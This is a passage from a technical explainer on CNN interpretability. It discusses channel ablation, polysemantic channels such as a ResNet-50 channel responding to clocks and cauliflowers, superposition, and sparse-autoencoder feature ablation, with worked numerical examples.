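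Amjad and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with signs of synergy in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 networks and of redundancy in later layers. Their networks had no convolutions, which may be part of the reason. They also asked a different question: whether the remaining neurons are enough to tell the classes apart. A late layer could have a hundred channels that each help to separate cats from trucks. The network could then lose many of them and still separate the two classes, even if no channel could reproduce another's activity.

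### What this means for comparing layers

If the arrangement of substitutes varies with depth, the same removal tests something different in each layer. Suppose an early channel has one exact duplicate, while a late channel has ten peers that can fill its role between them. Removing either channel alone may have no effect. If we instead remove a random quarter of each layer, the chance of losing both early copies, and with them the whole feature, is about 6%, as in the earlier example of duplicates. Early damage should therefore be rare but severe. The chance of losing at least one of the late channel's ten peers is 94%, but seven or eight of them survive on average, so late damage should be common but partial.

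Two layers that suffer the same average damage when channels are removed one at a time may differ greatly in how much they can lose. The average also hides differences within a layer. Many early channels closely resemble others, yet the filters whose removal hurt Inception-v3 most also tended to be early ones. The same layer can evidently contain both redundant channels and channels that no others can replace.

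A fairer comparison would measure the interaction in each layer. The test could remove one channel alone, then only the eight peers that best reproduce it, then all nine together. If these removals lower performance by 1, 6 and 20 points, the interaction is 20 − 1 − 6 = 13 points, which is strong evidence that the peers were compensating for the missing channel. Repeating the test with eight unrelated channels would show how much of the 13 points comes simply from removing more of the layer. Late layers would need larger groups because their support is spread across many channels.

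Even this would miss compensation outside the layer. Safaai and colleagues looked for substitutes mainly among channels of the same layer, but later layers may also make up for a loss, especially in a residual network, where shortcuts carry information around the removed channel. Removing a channel could therefore do no damage even if no other channel in its layer is a good substitute.

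## When channels and features do not correspond one to one

The tests for substitutes, like the earlier experiments, remove whole channels. Their results are easiest to interpret if each channel carries one feature and each feature sits in one channel. In a trained network, however, one channel may respond to several unrelated things, and one feature may be spread over many channels.

### A channel for clocks and cauliflowers

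A channel is polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where channel 1660 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

To find these channels, they first looked for channels relevant to at least two classes. They multiplied a channel's activity at each position by the effect of a small change in that activity on the class's score, then added up the products over all positions. A channel counted as relevant to a class if it supplied more than 3% of the layer's total in more than 75% of the class's training images.

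A channel that two classes share isn't necessarily polysemantic, since a fur detector could be relevant to a dozen breeds of dog. Hesse and colleagues therefore checked which channels in the previous layer drove the shared channel for each class. They compared the two patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, and called the channel polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5. Channel 1660 scored 0.47, just under the threshold. They set these thresholds by hand, but almost all the class pairs below 0.5 were also far apart in WordNet.

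They then split the channel without changing the network's output. Suppose the channel's weighted sum on some image consists of c from inputs that matter mainly for clocks, f from inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and s from all other inputs. The method makes three copies of the channel and deletes different input weights from each:

copy 1 = c + s, copy 2 = f + s, copy 3 = s

The original channel then receives copy 1 + copy 2 − copy 3 = c + f + s, the same as before. Without copy 3, s would count twice.

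Hesse and colleagues tested this on validation images for every polysemantic channel they had found in the layer. On images of the first class, the copy for that class had on average 114% of the original channel's activity, and the copy for the second class had −9%. On images of the second class, the matching copy had 125% and the other had −21%. The third copy's activity stayed close to zero. Generated images of what activates each copy of channel 1660 also looked cleaner, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock copy. The test covered one layer and pairs of classes, so it would not detect a channel with two unrelated roles within a single class.

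They did not remove channel 1660, but their relevance criterion gives a rough estimate of the effect. In a ResNet-50, only averaging and a weighted sum lie between the last ReLU and the class scores, so for a map taken after that ReLU, activity times effect is exactly how much a class's score drops when the map is set to zero. Removing the channel would lower the "digital clock" score on most photographs of clocks and the "cauliflower" score on most photographs of cauliflowers. The number of changed predictions would depend on how close the runner-up class was.

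The resulting class drops would not support any single label. Network dissection would keep only the better-matching concept, and the loss on the other class would look like a side effect. Someone who saw both losses might invent a label that covers them, such as "pale shapes on a dark background", and the same losses would seem to confirm it. Removing the two copies separately would be a better test, because removing the clock copy should impair recognition of clocks but not cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues do not report that experiment.

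### Features spread over several channels

The reverse mismatch arises when a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of values across many channels. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that vision networks store concepts as directions. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 channels, and the next layer measures it by multiplying each of those channels by 0.1 and adding up the results. The total is 1. Zeroing any one channel leaves 0.99, so removing channels one at a time would not reveal the feature. The channels need not be close substitutes for one another even though each loss is small, because each may also carry a different mixture of other features.

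A layer can even hold more features than it has channels if the features' directions overlap. This arrangement is known as superposition. Take two channels and three features:

| Feature | Value added to channel 1 | Value added to channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 0 |
| Car mirror | 0 | 1 |
| Clock face | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose later layers measure a feature by multiplying each channel's value by the feature's entry for that channel in the table and adding the two products. An image containing only a clock face then gives readings of 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 1 for "clock face", 0.6 for "beak" and 0.8 for "car mirror", so the correct feature has the highest reading. The next table shows the reading for each feature when only that feature is in the image.

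| Image contains | Intact | Channel 1 at zero | Channel 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car mirror | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock face | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Zeroing channel 1 erases beaks and leaves mirrors intact. A clock face then gives 0.64 for "clock face" but 0.8 for "car mirror", so the highest reading is wrong. If channel 2 is zeroed instead, the clock face gives 0.6 for "beak" and only 0.36 for "clock face". Accuracy on clocks would collapse after either removal, even though neither channel is a clock detector.

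Overlapping directions only work well if the features seldom occur together. A weak beak (0.6) next to a fairly strong mirror (0.8) would produce the same values as a clock face. Hesse and colleagues therefore expect superposition mainly among concepts that rarely appear in the same image, such as beaks and car mirrors.

Doumanoglou and colleagues add a complication. The direction in which a network writes a concept can differ from the direction in which it reads it, because the reading has to cancel out other things. Suppose snow adds 1 to channel 1 only, while bright sky adds 0.6 to channel 1 and 0.8 to channel 2. The next layer can measure snow as

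channel 1 − 0.75 · channel 2

because for sky this gives 0.6 − 0.75 · 0.8 = 0. Channel 2 contains no snow at all. But if a researcher sets it to zero, the correction disappears and sky gives a snow reading of 0.6. Removing a channel can thus damage the recognition of a feature that the channel never carried.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* uses "superposition" in a different sense, to describe its finding that each late channel, when worked backwards into a picture, retains the content of the whole scene. This finding does not show that the layer stores more features than it has channels.

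### Channels that respond to something missing

A label usually names what a channel responds to, but a channel can also depend on what is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a channel encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the channel's activation. A simple case would be

a = max(0, 2 · setter snout − 3 · spaniel snout)

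This channel has the value 2 when an Irish setter's snout is present at strength 1 and no spaniel is in view. Adding a spaniel's snout at the same strength reduces the value to 0. The positive part could also come from a constant bias, in which case the channel would be active by default until the unwanted concept appeared.

The images that activate this channel most would all show setters without spaniels, so they would not reveal the −3. A map of the important regions in those images would not reveal it either, because it can only highlight what the images contain. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the image patches that push the channel's value lowest. They measure this value before the ReLU, because after it a suppressed channel and an idle one would both be zero. They also calculate which regions affect a class's score in images of *other* classes, where the suppressing concept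 can occur.

The quantitative test used the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last convolutional part of the network. A 48-by-48-pixel patch was pasted into a random corner of each image, and the channel's average activation was measured again.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
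| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches had little effect, so an unnatural corner doesn't explain the suppression. The least activating patches lowered activity significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50.

These counts show that suppression is common, but they don't show that nearly every channel detects the absence of something nameable. Under the formal definition, any family of patterns that lowers a channel's value counts, and almost any filter with negative weights will have some. For the published examples, Hesse and colleagues chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand to get a consistent theme. The full sets show that several concepts can suppress the same channel, so a channel can be polysemantic in what suppresses it as well as in what activates it.

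The effect also varied with depth. The table gives the average activation in the third block of each of ResNet-50's four stages.

| Stage, from early to late | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Suppression was strong in the early and late layers and weak in the middle ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the absence of simple patterns is informative in early layers, that middle layers mostly build features from what is present, and that layers near the output need to rule out similar classes. However, they measured each block before its shortcut, so their measurements would miss absences carried over from earlier blocks.

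To test whether these absences affect predictions, the researchers took the most important channel in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer for each correctly classified image and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the image's border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. Most of that gap is hard to attribute to suppression, because a patch showing another dog also adds evidence for that dog. In a fairer comparison, they prevented any channel's activation from rising, and the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%.

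Hesse and colleagues found clearer evidence in a training experiment. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which all the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch next to them, and penalized it for using the patch as evidence of "benign". The network still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions shown with patches, which suggests that it had treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When they penalized this too, it recognized 43%.

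Zeroing the setter channel would not reveal its sensitivity to spaniels, because the channel is already at zero on photographs of spaniels. The network would lose accuracy only on setters, just as it would if the channel were an ordinary setter detector.

Removing the earlier channel that detects spaniel snouts could also be misleading. It would no longer suppress the setter channel, so the network would classify some spaniels as setters. The drop in accuracy on "Sussex spaniel" would look like lost evidence for spaniels, although part of it would come from stronger evidence for setters. Comparing the scores of both classes before and after the removal would separate the two effects.

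### Groups of channels that act together

If features are spread over several channels, removing channels in groups may be better than removing them one at a time. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* groups channels by their effect on the output rather than by when they are active. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the method estimates how much every channel of a ResNet-50 layer raises or lowers the predicted class's score. It uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline to the image.

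This gives one contribution per channel and image. The paper then uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks at a time, to look for sets of channels that tend to contribute together. It calls these sets modes and typically allows three times as many modes as the layer has channels.

Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth (fewer channels accounted for most of the total), and they became sparser towards the output. In early layers, a channel that strongly supported the predicted class at some positions usually opposed it about as strongly at others, but this relationship weakened with depth. Removing an early channel takes away both its support and its opposition, so the net effect on a class can be small even if the network uses the channel heavily.

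A channel with a negative contribution lowers a class's score, so removing it can help that class. This may explain some of the slight gains Zhou and colleagues saw in a few classes after removing single channels. They found no meaningful connection between those classes and the channels.

The removal experiment took the mode most closely correlated with each class and either removed its top channels or kept only those. For "black widow", removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could classify black widows and little else. Across classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations.

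That advantage is partly built in, because the method selects channels by their estimated effect on the output. The modes and the test samples also came from the same validation images, which may inflate the results somewhat.

Removing channels was much more effective in block 7 than in block 6, and the paper suggests that the network may represent meaning differently from block 7 on. But the architecture could explain part of the change. The paper seems to number the 16 blocks from 0 to 15, which would place the jump where ResNet-50 doubles its channels from 512 to 1,024 and halves the width and height of its feature maps. Removing 2% of the channels would then mean removing about 20 rather than 10.

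The modes show which channels work together for a class, but not which feature those channels supply. In a few examples from layer 7, two modes associated with "violin" picked out shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. Removing a mode's top channels also removes everything else those channels carry.

### Removing a learned direction

Researchers can avoid that last problem by subtracting one direction and leaving the rest of each channel in place. They usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's activations. It approximates the channel values x at a position (or averaged over the image) as

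x ≈ b + Σₖ zₖ · dₖ

where each dₖ is a learned direction and most of the coefficients zₖ are zero for any given input. There can be many more directions than channels. Ablating feature k means replacing x with x − zₖ · dₖ.

In the two-channel example, an image with both a clock face and a car mirror gives the values 0.6 and 1.8. Subtracting the clock's direction leaves 0 and 1, the values for a mirror alone. Zeroing channel 2 instead would erase the mirror and leave a trace of the clock. The subtraction works this well only if the autoencoder has found the right directions and assigns the right coefficients.

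Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used such directions to edit a ResNet-18 that distinguished ten classes. The autoencoder was trained on the averaged output of the last convolutional part. Suppressing the direction most typical of churches reduced accuracy on "church" to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes. Another direction was active on towers, both in photographs of churches and in those of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it slightly improved accuracy on chain saws and reduced it only on petrol pumps, although its activity alone would have led one to expect a loss on churches too. Flovik suggests that churches were unaffected because the network can also recognise them by their steeples and stained glass.

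His edit is not a clean subtraction, though. It multiplies each channel's weights in the final layer by

max(0, 1 − α · |cⱼ|)

where cⱼ is the direction's entry for channel j and α sets the strength. Suppressing the clock's direction in the two-channel example at α = 1 would cut the weights of channel 1 to 40% and those of channel 2 to 20%, weakening beaks and mirrors as well. The method is closer to a graded ablation of many channels at once.

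A learned direction needs the same scrutiny as a channel label. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a direction can match a true feature perfectly even if the autoencoder fails to activate it when the feature is present. In a toy model with known features, the paper measures how specific an ablation is by dividing the drop in the target feature by the average change in the others. If the target falls by 0.8 and the others change by 0.05 on average, the ratio is 16. A ratio near 1 would mean that the ablation affected the target about as much as the other features.

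Training the autoencoder again can also change the result. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired up their most similar directions. Li ablated a direction and, separately, its partner, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′:

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

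A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A partner whose effect points the same way at half the size just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Directions per autoencoder | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an autoencoder whose directions stayed random, so the matches are far better than chance. But the same edit often had a different effect after retraining. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched well in both the direction and the weights that activate it still failed. Replacing a feature with a weighted mixture of all the directions in the other autoencoder raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345, so most failures were not caused by one feature splitting into several.

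DINOv2 and SigLIP process an image as a set of tokens, one vector per patch, and neither is a convolutional network, so Li's percentages may not apply to convolutional layers. The contribution study varied the random seed in a ResNet-50 and found nearly identical results, but only after adding together all the modes linked to each class. Two runs could divide a class's channels among modes differently and still give the same sum.

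### Channels compared with other directions

Zhou and colleagues found that removing channels from late layers damaged single classes more than removing random directions did. This is evidence that channels are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of channels, even if the network stores features in superposition. A plausible reason is that a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives channels a role in the computation that a random mixture lacks.

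But a channel can hold concentrated information about classes without having a single meaning. Channel 1660 would probably do well in that comparison, because removing it should hurt recognition of both clocks and cauliflowers more than removing a random direction would. The control measures the largest loss in any one class, regardless of whether an unrelated class also suffers.

Some groupings are more informative than single channels. In the contribution study, modes correlated more closely with ImageNet classes than individual channels did, even though the autoencoder was trained without class labels. The results are consistent with channels being better units than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones. None of these studies tests that ranking directly. A direct test would remove a channel, a learned direction and a random direction from the same convolutional layer, taking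 away the same amount of activity each time.

Channels also have the practical advantage that removing one is easy to reproduce. Two researchers who zero channel 1660 at the same point in the same network make the same intervention, but if each trains an autoencoder and removes its "clock" direction, they may remove different directions.
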